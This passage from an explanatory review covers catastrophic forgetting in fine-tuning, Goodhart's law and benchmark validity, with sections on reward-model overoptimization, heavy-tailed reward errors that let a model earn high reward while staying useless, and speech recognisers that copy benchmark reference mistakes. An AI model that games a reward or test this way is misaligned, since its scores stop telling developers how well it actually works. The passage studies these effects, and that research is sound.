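No method had the best score in both columns, and the team concluded that none removed the trade-off completely. The LoRA result probably understates how well LoRA can perform, because LoRA usually needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning.

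TALR, the team's own method, multiplies the loss on each token (a word or part of a word) by a weight proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token and τ adjusts to the difficulty of the batch. If τ is 1, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets nine times the weight of one with a probability of 0.1. The weight of a hard token rises as the model gets better at predicting it.

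*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) objects that hard words are often what the model needs to learn, especially in subjects its original training hardly covered. Jinghpaw is one such subject. The paper instead adapts the learning rate to the loss, so hard words still contribute to learning.

### Choosing settings with both scores in view

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that much of the forgetting in earlier studies came from choosing training settings only for their score on the new task. They trained a model with seven billion weights to select software tools, and tested it on nine kinds of older ability, including programming, general knowledge and refusal of harmful requests. The settings with the best tool-use score caused severe forgetting. Compared with those settings, a lower learning rate with fewer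 examples per step reduced the tool-use score by 1.03 points, or one item on the 97-item test, and preserved 9.27 more points on the older abilities.

They recommend adding the gain on the new task to the change in the average old score, and choosing the settings with the highest total. Their procedure starts with a small batch and a moderate learning rate. If the old score falls by more than two points, the next run uses a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one. This took four runs per task instead of 21 and found the best settings for two of three tasks. Three of the nine older abilities were enough to guide the choice.

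Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign, such as how far the weights had moved or how the training loss behaved, that would work without any test of older abilities, but found none. A developer who dismisses the old benchmark as faulty therefore needs some other test of older abilities to notice serious damage.

Most of the losses in the experiments came from tasks where the model had to write something, such as code or an answer in a required format. Scores on most multiple-choice tests fell much less. The models may have kept much of their knowledge but become worse at putting it into an acceptable answer. That is still a loss for users, but it may be easier to fix than missing knowledge.

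A lower learning rate doesn't always help. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a model whose score for following instructions started at 64.2%. One pass through the training data lowered it to 54.3% at a learning rate of 0.00005, and to 40.5% at 0.00001. A second pass at the lower rate left it at 41.6%. The lower rate was still ten times the one that worked well in the medical experiment, which used a different model and task. Developers have to test several rates, since no single value counts as small for every model.

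### Learning from the model's own answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce an answer that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Several studies have found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

An invented example shows why rewarding any correct answer might change a model less than supervised training does. Before training, a model answers a question with correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers 60% of the time. Training that rewards any correct answer can remove the wrong ones and keep A three times as likely as B, giving 75% and 25%. If the reference answer is B, supervised training pushes the model towards giving B 100% of the time. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.92 in the first case and 2.30 in the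 second. Shenfeld and colleagues found that larger divergences go with more forgetting. They also proved that keeping the model's own correct answers in their original proportions gives the smallest divergence possible once the wrong answers are removed.

They also compared four methods on chemistry questions to check whether the benefit comes from learning from wrong answers, which supervised training normally doesn't involve. The two methods that used the model's own answers preserved more of its older abilities than the two that used answers from elsewhere, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

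*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with models of up to eight billion weights. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning usually made little difference, which fits the penalty's failure in the InstructGPT experiments. Supervised training on correct answers written by the original model still caused forgetting, but there was much less when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This takes less computation than full reinforcement learning, where the model writes new answers throughout training.

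Chen, Razin and colleagues also tried supervised training with a learning rate ten times lower. The model forgot less but never reached the same score on the new task, even after ten passes over the data instead of two. Joshi and colleagues dispute that supervised training requires a trade-off between learning a new task and keeping existing abilities. They repeated the experiment in which Chen, Razin and colleagues had seen the worst forgetting, and found settings for supervised training that matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

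Joshi and colleagues then compared well-tuned supervised training with self-distillation. In self-distillation, the model writes an answer, and a copy of the model that can see the reference suggests how probable each next word should have been. The model therefore learns from its own answers even though the data contains only references. The table gives changes in percentage points:

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss elsewhere |
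|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Supervised training did about as well as self-distillation on chemistry and tool use, but not on the bar exam, a test of legal reasoning. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of no more than three points elsewhere, supervised training gained 7.3 points on the exam and self-distillation gained 18.5. Good settings therefore explain much of the difference between the methods, but not all of it.

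Reinforcement learning can also lower benchmark scores a lot. In the InstructGPT experiments, plain reinforcement learning left the model 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2, whereas supervised training left it only four points below. The later experiments mostly rewarded answers that a program could check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. InstructGPT instead used a reward model trained to predict which answers contractors liked, and training too hard to raise that model's score can produce answers that nobody wants.

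Translation is closer to the InstructGPT case, because no program can reliably check whether a Jinghpaw translation is correct. A team could use BLEU as the reward, but the model would then learn the references' wording along with any mistakes in them. The model must also sometimes produce good translations for training to reward, and these might be rare with a baseline of about 2 BLEU on narratives.

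### Averaging the old and new weights

Developers can also repair a model after training. Let θ₀ be the weights before training and θ₁ the weights afterwards. A program calculates

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

for each weight, with α between 0 and 1. The result is a single model of the usual size. Trying another value of α requires no further training, only another round of tests.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared averaging a model's weights from before and after training with stopping early, penalties on weight changes, LoRA and several other methods. The team trained a model with three billion weights to give answers that people prefer, then tested its reading, common sense and French translation. Averaging gave a better trade-off between preferred answers and test scores than nearly all the alternatives. It also beat mixing in old training text on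 two of the three tests, even when the team used four times as much old text as new. That old text was still only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

The team improved the method by dividing the model's layers into three groups and choosing a separate α for each. With an average α of 0.2, this changed the scores of Zephyr-7B-β, an existing chat model, as follows:

| Test | Before averaging | After averaging |
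|---|---|---|
| Answers that GPT-4 preferred to the comparison answers | 8.10% | 9.32% |
| Reading comprehension | 37.47 | 38.93 |
| Common sense | 66.34 | 66.55 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 |

All four scores improved, so the original chat model was inside the frontier. The gains were small, though, and the team says averaging reduced the alignment tax without eliminating it.

Averaging did much worse in the medical experiment by Lin, Wang and colleagues, where it preserved general abilities but cut medical accuracy from 53.4% to 19.8%. This may be because the medical models had more to learn. A chat model mainly learns to present abilities it already has, whereas the medical models probably had to learn unfamiliar formulas, and mixing in the old weights may have undone that learning. The theory in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* also predicts that averaging helps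 more when the old and new tasks are similar.

It is hard to say which case Jinghpaw resembles, because the NLLB models could already translate some Jinghpaw but were very poor at narratives. The team could find out with little compute by averaging each fine-tuned model with its baseline at several values of α and rerunning the three existing tests.

Another remedy leaves the original model's weights unchanged. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 points. In one case, a model's mathematics score rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions about format. The paper proposes giving the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model as context for writing its own answer. This wouldn't work with NLLB, which can only translate the text it receives and can't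 use part of it as guidance.

### Points that a better model should lose

All these remedies assume that the old score is worth keeping. That is reasonable for points a model earns by translating correctly, but some points come from matching wrong references. In the earlier example of a model with 60 correct items out of 100, eight were of this kind. If a model gives the right answer to such an item a probability of 90%, it can't give the wrong reference more than 10%. However gently it is trained, the model can't both translate that item correctly and score well on it.

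If a team judges its training by whether the model's score returns to 60, it will favour settings that preserve the eight mistakes. Mixing in old text, taking smaller steps and averaging weights all preserve old behaviour, whether it is good or bad. Judging by the sum of the old and new scores has the same flaw, because recovering a mistake raises the sum as much as recovering a skill.

Points that depend on conventions are less of a problem, because a model can learn to use different conventions in different contexts. Training on both stories and news could teach the Jinghpaw model to use the storyteller's particle "da" only in stories. The model would then improve on both tests, and the improvement on news would be real.

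How many points a better model should lose depends on the test and on how good the models already are. Translation from Jinghpaw into English has sound reference translations, so models can't gain points there by matching errors in them. But if the developers of the better English–German system had used every remedy to win back its five missing BLEU points, they might have made its translations worse. The proof that accuracy and naturalness trade off in translation also implies a limit beyond which no training method can improve one without reducing the other.

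An experiment that keeps both scores high shows that a drop was avoidable, but a failed attempt doesn't rule that out, because someone may later find better settings. Even a successful attempt doesn't necessarily show why the score recovered. Ouyang and colleagues recovered ten BLEU points in French by mixing in old text, but they scored those translations only with BLEU. Some of the gain may reflect better translations, and some may reflect a return to the references' wording.

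## The view that any measure fails once it is optimised

Some researchers expect doubts like the one about InstructGPT's French scores to arise wherever people optimise a measure, an idea known as Goodhart's law. On their view, a high benchmark score partly reflects the work that went into raising it, so it would be unsurprising if training on authentic data lowered it. Realistic tests and user ratings would also become less reliable measures once developers trained for them.

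### Where the law comes from

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, remarked that an observed pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*). For example, a central bank might notice that prices rise when the money supply grows, and try to hold prices down by limiting the money supply. Banks and borrowers then change their behaviour, and the old link may break.

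The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he warned that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

Most people know the law in a different wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised this version in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, credit it to Keith Hoskin, who had published it a year before Strathern.

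Campbell was worried about people with something to gain, but Goodhart's version applies even when everyone is honest. The popular version covers both cases but leaves out Goodhart's "tend to", so a tendency sounds like a rule without exceptions.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks. Developers may train on public data that contains the test items, report only their best results, or tune a model to please its raters. The score then depends less on the model's ability and more on those efforts.

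### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a developer trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest benchmark score, that version is probably good, but it was probably also lucky with the test items. Its score therefore overstates its ability.

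In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system into a range where the relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. BLEU is an example. When translation systems differ widely in quality, the better ones usually share more wording with the reference translations and so score higher. But among the three strong English–German systems that Freitag, Grangier and Caswell compared, people least liked the one with the highest ordinary BLEU score.

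Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the score without affecting the target. The Swiss German test set spells out all its numbers, so a developer could add a rule that turns "2½" into "zweieinhalb". The model would score better without understanding dialect any better. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in test-taking, which makes scores on one test less useful for predicting scores on another.

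Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different goals. The host of a leaderboard wants to find good speech recognisers, but a developer may only want first place, and can buy training recordings that closely resemble the test recordings. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras.

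*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version, disputes this grouping. It argues that the original law doesn't seem to have been about regressional effects, and that any definition wide enough to include them is very broad. Regressional effects occur almost everywhere, so someone who counts them can truthfully say that every imperfect measure suffers from Goodhart's law. But this claim is much weaker than it sounds, because the effects are usually mild.

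### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a score M equals the target G plus an error Z, where G and Z are independent and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Gao and colleagues give the expected target for a model whose score is m:

expected G = mean of G + (m − mean of M) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality.

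In an invented example, a developer trains many versions of a model. Their true quality has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, and the benchmark adds an error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Differences in true quality therefore account for 4 / (4 + 4), or half, of the variance in scores. A version that scores 56 is 6 points above the mean, but its expected quality is only 3 points above it, at 53.

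| Versions tried | Expected score of the top scorer | Its expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 54.4 | 52.2 |
| 100 | 57.1 | 53.5 |
| 1,000 | 59.2 | 54.6 |

The overstatement grows from 2.2 points with ten versions to 4.6 with a thousand. But the chosen version's quality keeps rising too, so the developer is right to try more versions and keep the top scorer, and would be mistaken only in believing its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, since anyone who knows roughly how noisy the score is can correct for it. Testing the chosen version on fresh items also works, provided its luck on the old items doesn't carry over.

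The errors need not be independent of the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the two vary together. Let a be the variance of the target, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is negative if errors tend to be large when the target is low. If both still follow a joint normal distribution, then among models that score above a high threshold m, the expected target is approximately

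m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They prove this for targets that vary more than the errors. In that case the fraction is always positive, and the target keeps rising with the score even as the correlation between the two among the selected models falls towards zero. They call this result "benign" Goodhart. Under these assumptions, any fall in the target must have some other cause.

### Proxies that leave something out

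*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes one reason a measure can fail once it is optimised. In its model, a person cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and a machine maximises a score that includes only some of them.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is hardest of all. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The states in this table are invented to fit that set-up, and every row uses the full 100:

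| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Some optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| More | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first stage helps, because revenue and engagement started very low. After that, each small gain in the proxy comes with a large loss of diversity and well-being. By the end, users and designers are worse off than at the start, even though the proxy has risen throughout.

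Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy for long enough makes people arbitrarily worse off if two conditions hold. The first is, roughly, that people can't keep their utility above any given level while some attributes grow or shrink without limit. The second is that the attributes left out of the proxy can fall far enough. Stopping early avoids this harm, and changing the proxy at intervals to include whatever has become scarce can also avoid it.

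The result applies to realistic tests as much as to benchmarks. A Jinghpaw score based only on folk tales leaves out news, medical advice and school forms. If the model's capacity were fully used, a team that kept raising the folk-tale score would eventually make the model worse at those other uses. The experiments with gentler training suggest that models often have spare capacity, so this decline may come later than the theory implies.

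### The curves for reward models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured a rise and fall of this kind in language models, using reward models like InstructGPT's, which had learned people's preferences. Collecting enough human ratings to trace the whole curve would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion weights in place of the humans. They used its preferences on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller reward models, which had between three million and three billion weights. A small model's score served as the proxy for the large model's score, which was the target.

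They raised the proxy score by two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The target score, set to zero at the start, followed these formulas:

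best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the target improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. With best-of-n, the target peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

The team chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then checked its predictions for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a developer could optimise against them further. More preference data generally helped too, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not overoptimise sooner. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

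Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise can't make the target fall, so they attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may really be better among those in the reward model's training data. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any of those, and the reward model still scores them highly. Collecting new preferences during optimisation should help. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the target.

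The large reward model is itself a proxy for human preferences, so the curves leave out any difference between its scores and those preferences. The team acknowledges this limitation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods that use no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the target. But a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

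Newer work asks how far a given amount of preference data can take a model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified setting where the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the expected gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), increasing it further can't raise this limit, because the data contain too little information about which answers are best.

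They tested the part about data using a reward model with 70 billion weights as the target and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is simply proportional to that square root, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and with noisy labels it fitted the results for the smallest reward model slightly better.

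### Rare but enormous errors

Noise can still do harm if a few errors are huge. This happens when the errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution, as with city sizes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty does not protect against such errors.

Suppose the original model gives a worthless answer once in a million tries, and the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000 points. Training the model to give it once in a thousand tries raises the average reward by about one point. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, because nearly all the other answers stay the same. If the tail were light and the chance of an error of size x fell like e^(−x), the answer would start with a probability of e^(−1000), and raising that to one in a thousand would take a KL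 divergence of about 0.99. As the errors become larger and rarer, the KL divergence needed for the same gain in reward shrinks towards zero in the first case but not in the light-tailed one.

When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the original model and being no more useful. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist, but whether training would find one depends on how it searches. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, loosening the penalty for moving away from the original makes the best model more and more useful.

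They also checked two open reward models for heavy tails, and the scores were mostly consistent with light ones. An automatic search for high-scoring text found only modest scores, on text that a normal chat model would almost never write. This danger was therefore probably small for those reward models, although the team doubts that the models' errors were independent of quality.

Tails also affect how selective a developer can safely be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, offer a rough rule for scores with thick-tailed errors. If ρ is the correlation between score and target, selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may do harm. By this rule, a developer with a correlation of 0.99 should keep at least the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, by contrast, their formula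 implies that a score with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until the developer is picking about one candidate in fifty billion.

Most of these results assume that errors are independent of the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out an example in which the largest errors tend to occur where the target is lowest. Selecting for the score then drives the target towards its minimum. This happens faster when the tail is lighter, so a light tail alone does not guarantee safety. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) cites the earlier results on tails to argue for a limit on how hard anyone should optimise general-purpose AI.

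Benchmark scores are less prone to huge errors than reward models are. BLEU cannot exceed 100 and WER cannot fall below 0%, so a mistake in the test can improve a model's score by only a limited amount. The mathematics of heavy tails therefore applies only loosely to benchmarks, and incomplete proxies and learned conventions are more likely problems.

### A tendency with conditions

Taken literally, the popular wording means that every test becomes useless as soon as anyone tries to do well on it. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) comes close to this view, arguing that optimising for a measure, "however weakly", makes people more likely to miss the target. The noise example supports that claim if missing the target means getting a worse result than the score indicated, but contradicts it if missing means ending up worse off than before, since the top scorer of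 a thousand versions was better than the top scorer of ten.

Gao and colleagues' curves also rise before they fall. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a theoretical version of this pattern. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe, but for any amount of information about people's real goals, some proxy lets a less capable agent improve on the present. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

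*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects most plainly to the strict reading. It argues that although proxies can fail, not every proxy is harmful, and stronger optimisation does not always hurt the target. The outcome depends on the measure, the choices available and the setting. A correlation found before the measure was optimised is not sufficient evidence, so the paper recommends testing a proxy under the same optimisation pressure it will face in use.

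Weak optimisation of a good proxy usually seems to help, which fits the evidence that rankings of models often survive years of heavy benchmark use. It is hard to know when it has stopped helping, because the proxy score can keep rising after performance on the target has started to fall. To detect that fall, a developer needs some other measurement of the target.

### The law in reverse

Goodhart's law describes what happens when people optimise a proxy, but in the disputed case a developer trains a model for something closer to the target, and the proxy score falls. The law explains the fall only if earlier optimisation had raised the score above what the model's ability justified. Further training can then remove the excess.

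In the noise example, the top scorer of 100 versions had an expected score of 57.1 and an expected quality of 53.5, so about 3.5 points of its score were luck. Suppose the developer fine-tunes it on authentic data, which raises its quality by two points and changes its answers so much that the old luck no longer applies. Its expected score is then about 55.5, roughly one and a half points lower than before, even though the model has improved.

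But the score would also have dropped by 3.5 points if the developer had fine-tuned the model on material that taught it nothing and only re-randomised the luck in its score. A fall in an inflated score is therefore not evidence of progress by itself.

In the Jinghpaw experiment, this effect was probably small. The NLLB team used the development portion of FLORES-200 to choose between training methods, but it chose for about 200 languages at once, so chance results on the Jinghpaw sentences would have had little influence. The test that replaced the names in FLORES sentences also showed little sign that NLLB-600M had adapted to the benchmark.

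The narrative score may be inflated as well, because Taguchi and colleagues chose model versions partly by their BLEU on narrative sentences, where the particle "da" can raise the score. Under Goodhart's law, how far to trust the realistic score or the benchmark depends on how hard each has been optimised and by what method, not on which is more realistic.

### Speech models that copy the test's mistakes

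Speech recognition offers the best measurement so far of how many points come from fitting a benchmark. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open speech recognisers, mainly on European Parliament speeches from VoxPopuli but also on audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. They all work at Hume AI, a voice AI company, and some have published their own speech benchmark, so they have a stake in the subject. Their code is public.

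Three probes each look at places where the sound alone gives a model no good basis for producing the exact words in the reference.

The first probe uses mistakes in the references. For example, a speaker says "in a role", but the reference has "in a position". A model that transcribes the audio accurately should write "role". To find these mistakes, the team ran four of the models on every clip and flagged each place where all four differed from the reference in the same way. This gave 1,113 mistakes in 745 clips, affecting about 3% of the words in the test. Human annotators had separately corrected the same test set, and their corrections included 93% of the flagged mistakes.

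The table shows the share of mistakes that each model copied. The first six models have the lowest WER on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%. The last column uses parliamentary recordings from June 2026, made after all the models had finished training.

| Model | Flagged mistakes | Mistakes found by human annotators | Flagged mistakes in new recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere-Transcribe | 30% | 52% | 12% |
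| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 41% | 15% |
| Granite-Speech | 21% | 42% | 12% |
| Higgs-Audio | 21% | 39% | 17% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 19% | 38% | 19% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 38% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9% | 19% | 9% |
| Moonshine | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| Whisper | 2% | 8% | 7% |

The six best scorers copied between 18% and 30% of the flagged mistakes. The five models with a WER of 6.5% or above copied at most 10%. Four of those five had also flagged the mistakes, which could make them look too good. The team scored each of the four only on mistakes that the other three had flagged, but similar models may still agree with one another. The human corrections are a better safeguard, and they separate the same two groups.

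Copying mistakes matters a good deal at the top of the leaderboard, where the six leading models are only 0.4 points of WER apart. If the flagged mistakes affect 3% of the words, a model that copies 30% of those mistakes has a WER roughly 0.8 points lower than one that copies 2%.

Most of the difference disappears on the new recordings. The six leaders' average falls from 22% to 14.5%, while the other models' average rises from 5% to 11%. So the leaders' copying is largely specific to the old test, although Phi-4 copied just as much in the new recordings. The rise among the other models is harder to explain, but it may mean that some of the newly flagged mistakes were not mistakes.

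For the second probe, the team silenced every mention of a number in a clip and checked whether the model wrote the number anyway. The best-scoring models did so up to about 40% of the time on the public benchmarks. Some of these were legitimate guesses from context. Most models recovered only slightly more numbers from the old parliamentary clips than from new ones, but Cohere's model recovered 18.5% from the old clips and 7.4% from the new.

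The third probe tests whether models match each benchmark's spelling. VoxPopuli references always use "Mr" and LibriSpeech references use "Mister", which sounds the same. A model that always used one spelling would match only one benchmark, and a model that chose at random could not match both more than half the time. Six of the 11 models did clearly better than that. Eight also beat chance on pairs such as "anyone" and "any one", where LibriSpeech uses both spellings. These models must be using something in the recording to tell which spelling the reference has.

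To find out what triggers this copying, Lebryk and colleagues had a speech synthesiser read the same sentences in different voices. The models copied about as many mistakes with imitations of speakers from the test set as with the real recordings. Many models copied far fewer with a stock voice, and imitations of the new parliamentary speakers often gave results closer to those for the stock voice. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a real test clip cut Cohere's copying rate from 30% to 6%.

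The models could still recognise the words they left out. VoxPopuli's reference transcripts omit the "Thank you, Mr President" that opens many speeches. On full clips, five of the six leading models never transcribed the phrase, and the sixth did so 6% of the time. When the team cut the clips down to the phrase alone, the six models transcribed it between 67% and 100% of the time.

The closest match to the disputed case is an experiment on the models' internal activity. The team compared this activity when a clip was followed by VoxPopuli audio and when it was followed by other speech, then removed the difference at one layer. In three models, this reduced the copying of mistakes by 82% to 92%. These models became more accurate, with WER against the corrected transcripts falling by 25% to 40%, but their WER against the published references, which the benchmark uses, got worse.

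All the clips in that experiment contained a flagged mistake, so the gain on ordinary speech would be much smaller. The same intervention did not help Phi-4, and it garbled Higgs-Audio's output. It was also a targeted edit rather than fine-tuning. Still, the experiment shows that the pattern can occur when a model loses a behaviour that helped only on the test. Fine-tuning one of these models on conversations might have a similar effect, but nobody seems to have tried it.

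It is also not known how the models came to copy mistakes. In a widely used version of VoxPopuli, about 40% of the speakers in the test set also appear in the training data, but the leading models copied no more mistakes from those speakers than from the others. Most of the models that copied heavily had trained on less than a million hours of speech, whereas Qwen3-ASR trained on 40 million. A benchmark's own recordings may have more influence when the training set is small, but the comparison involves too few models to be sure.

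### Test sets that nobody can download

Leaderboard hosts have begun to hide some of their test data. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (May 2026) announced 11 private English test sets totalling about 30 hours of speech. They include read sentences and spontaneous conversations in American, British, Australian, Canadian and Indian accents. Developers submit a model, and the leaderboard's staff run it on the private recordings.

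Hugging Face publishes average scores by accent and style but no scores for individual sets, so that developers can't easily target one. It leaves the private sets out of the default ranking, but users can include them and see how many places each model gains or loses.

Two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI, supplied the recordings. A speech researcher commented under the announcement that both also sell training data to developers of speech recognisers. Hugging Face had asked them not to give these recordings to clients, but it accepts that similar recordings from the same company could help a model. Using two suppliers reduces that advantage but does not remove it.

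Keeping a test set private makes it hard for a model to learn its mistakes and spelling habits, but does much less about noise. A developer who submits twenty versions and advertises the one that scores highest will still overstate its quality, as in the example with invented scores. Lebryk and colleagues also favour private test sets, but their June 2026 recordings suggest an easier precaution: testing each model on speech recorded after its training ended.

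## Whether benchmark scores predict performance in use

People who blame the benchmark for a falling score doubt that it predicts how well a model works in use, while those who think the model has lost some ability usually trust the benchmark. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly by scoring many models on both a benchmark and something closer to real use. Their results show whether models with higher benchmark scores tend to do better in use, but a developer with one fine-tuned model needs to know whether a change to that model moves both scores in the same direction.

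### Why the two questions can have different answers

In this invented example, a developer compares five models and then fine-tunes model C:

| Model | Benchmark score | Score in use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 34 |
| B | 50 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 53 |
| D | 70 | 66 |
| E | 80 | 74 |
| C after fine-tuning | 55 | 60 |

The benchmark ranks the original five models in the same order as their scores in use, and the correlation between the columns is 0.998. A straight line fitted to the five models implies that a five-point drop on the benchmark goes with a drop of about five points in use. But when fine-tuning lowered C's benchmark score by five points, its score in use rose by seven. If the fine-tuned version replaces the original C, the correlation is still 0.96, so the exception would be hard to notice in a study of many models.

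This can happen because models differ from one another mainly in things that help with almost every task, such as size and the amount of training data. Suppose each score is the sum of a shared ability g and a part that matters only for that score:

benchmark = g + b

use = g + u

If the three parts vary independently, with a standard deviation of 12 for g and 3 for both b and u, the correlation across models between benchmark score and performance in use is 144 / (144 + 9), or 0.94. Fine-tuning on a small corpus might still leave g unchanged, lower b by five points and raise u by five. The high correlation doesn't make that less likely, because it measures how existing models differ, not what a particular kind of training does.

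### The record in image recognition

The most thorough studies of whether benchmark scores predict performance come from image recognition, and the main ones date from 2019 to 2023. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade, and many suspected that the gains no longer meant much. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building a second test the same way as the first. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, had online workers pick those that fitted each category, and kept 10,000. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small pictures in ten categories.

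Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed. The ImageNet model with the highest original accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third on the new test, while the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and came 64th on both. For ImageNet, the scores followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

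so each point gained on the old photographs went with slightly more than a point on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the slope was 1.69. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old photographs, the newest models should have lost the most, and they generally lost less than older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

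The result is strong evidence that ImageNet was still useful for comparing models despite its heavy use as a benchmark. It is weaker evidence about how models perform in practice, because the second test had the same categories and its images came from the same website.

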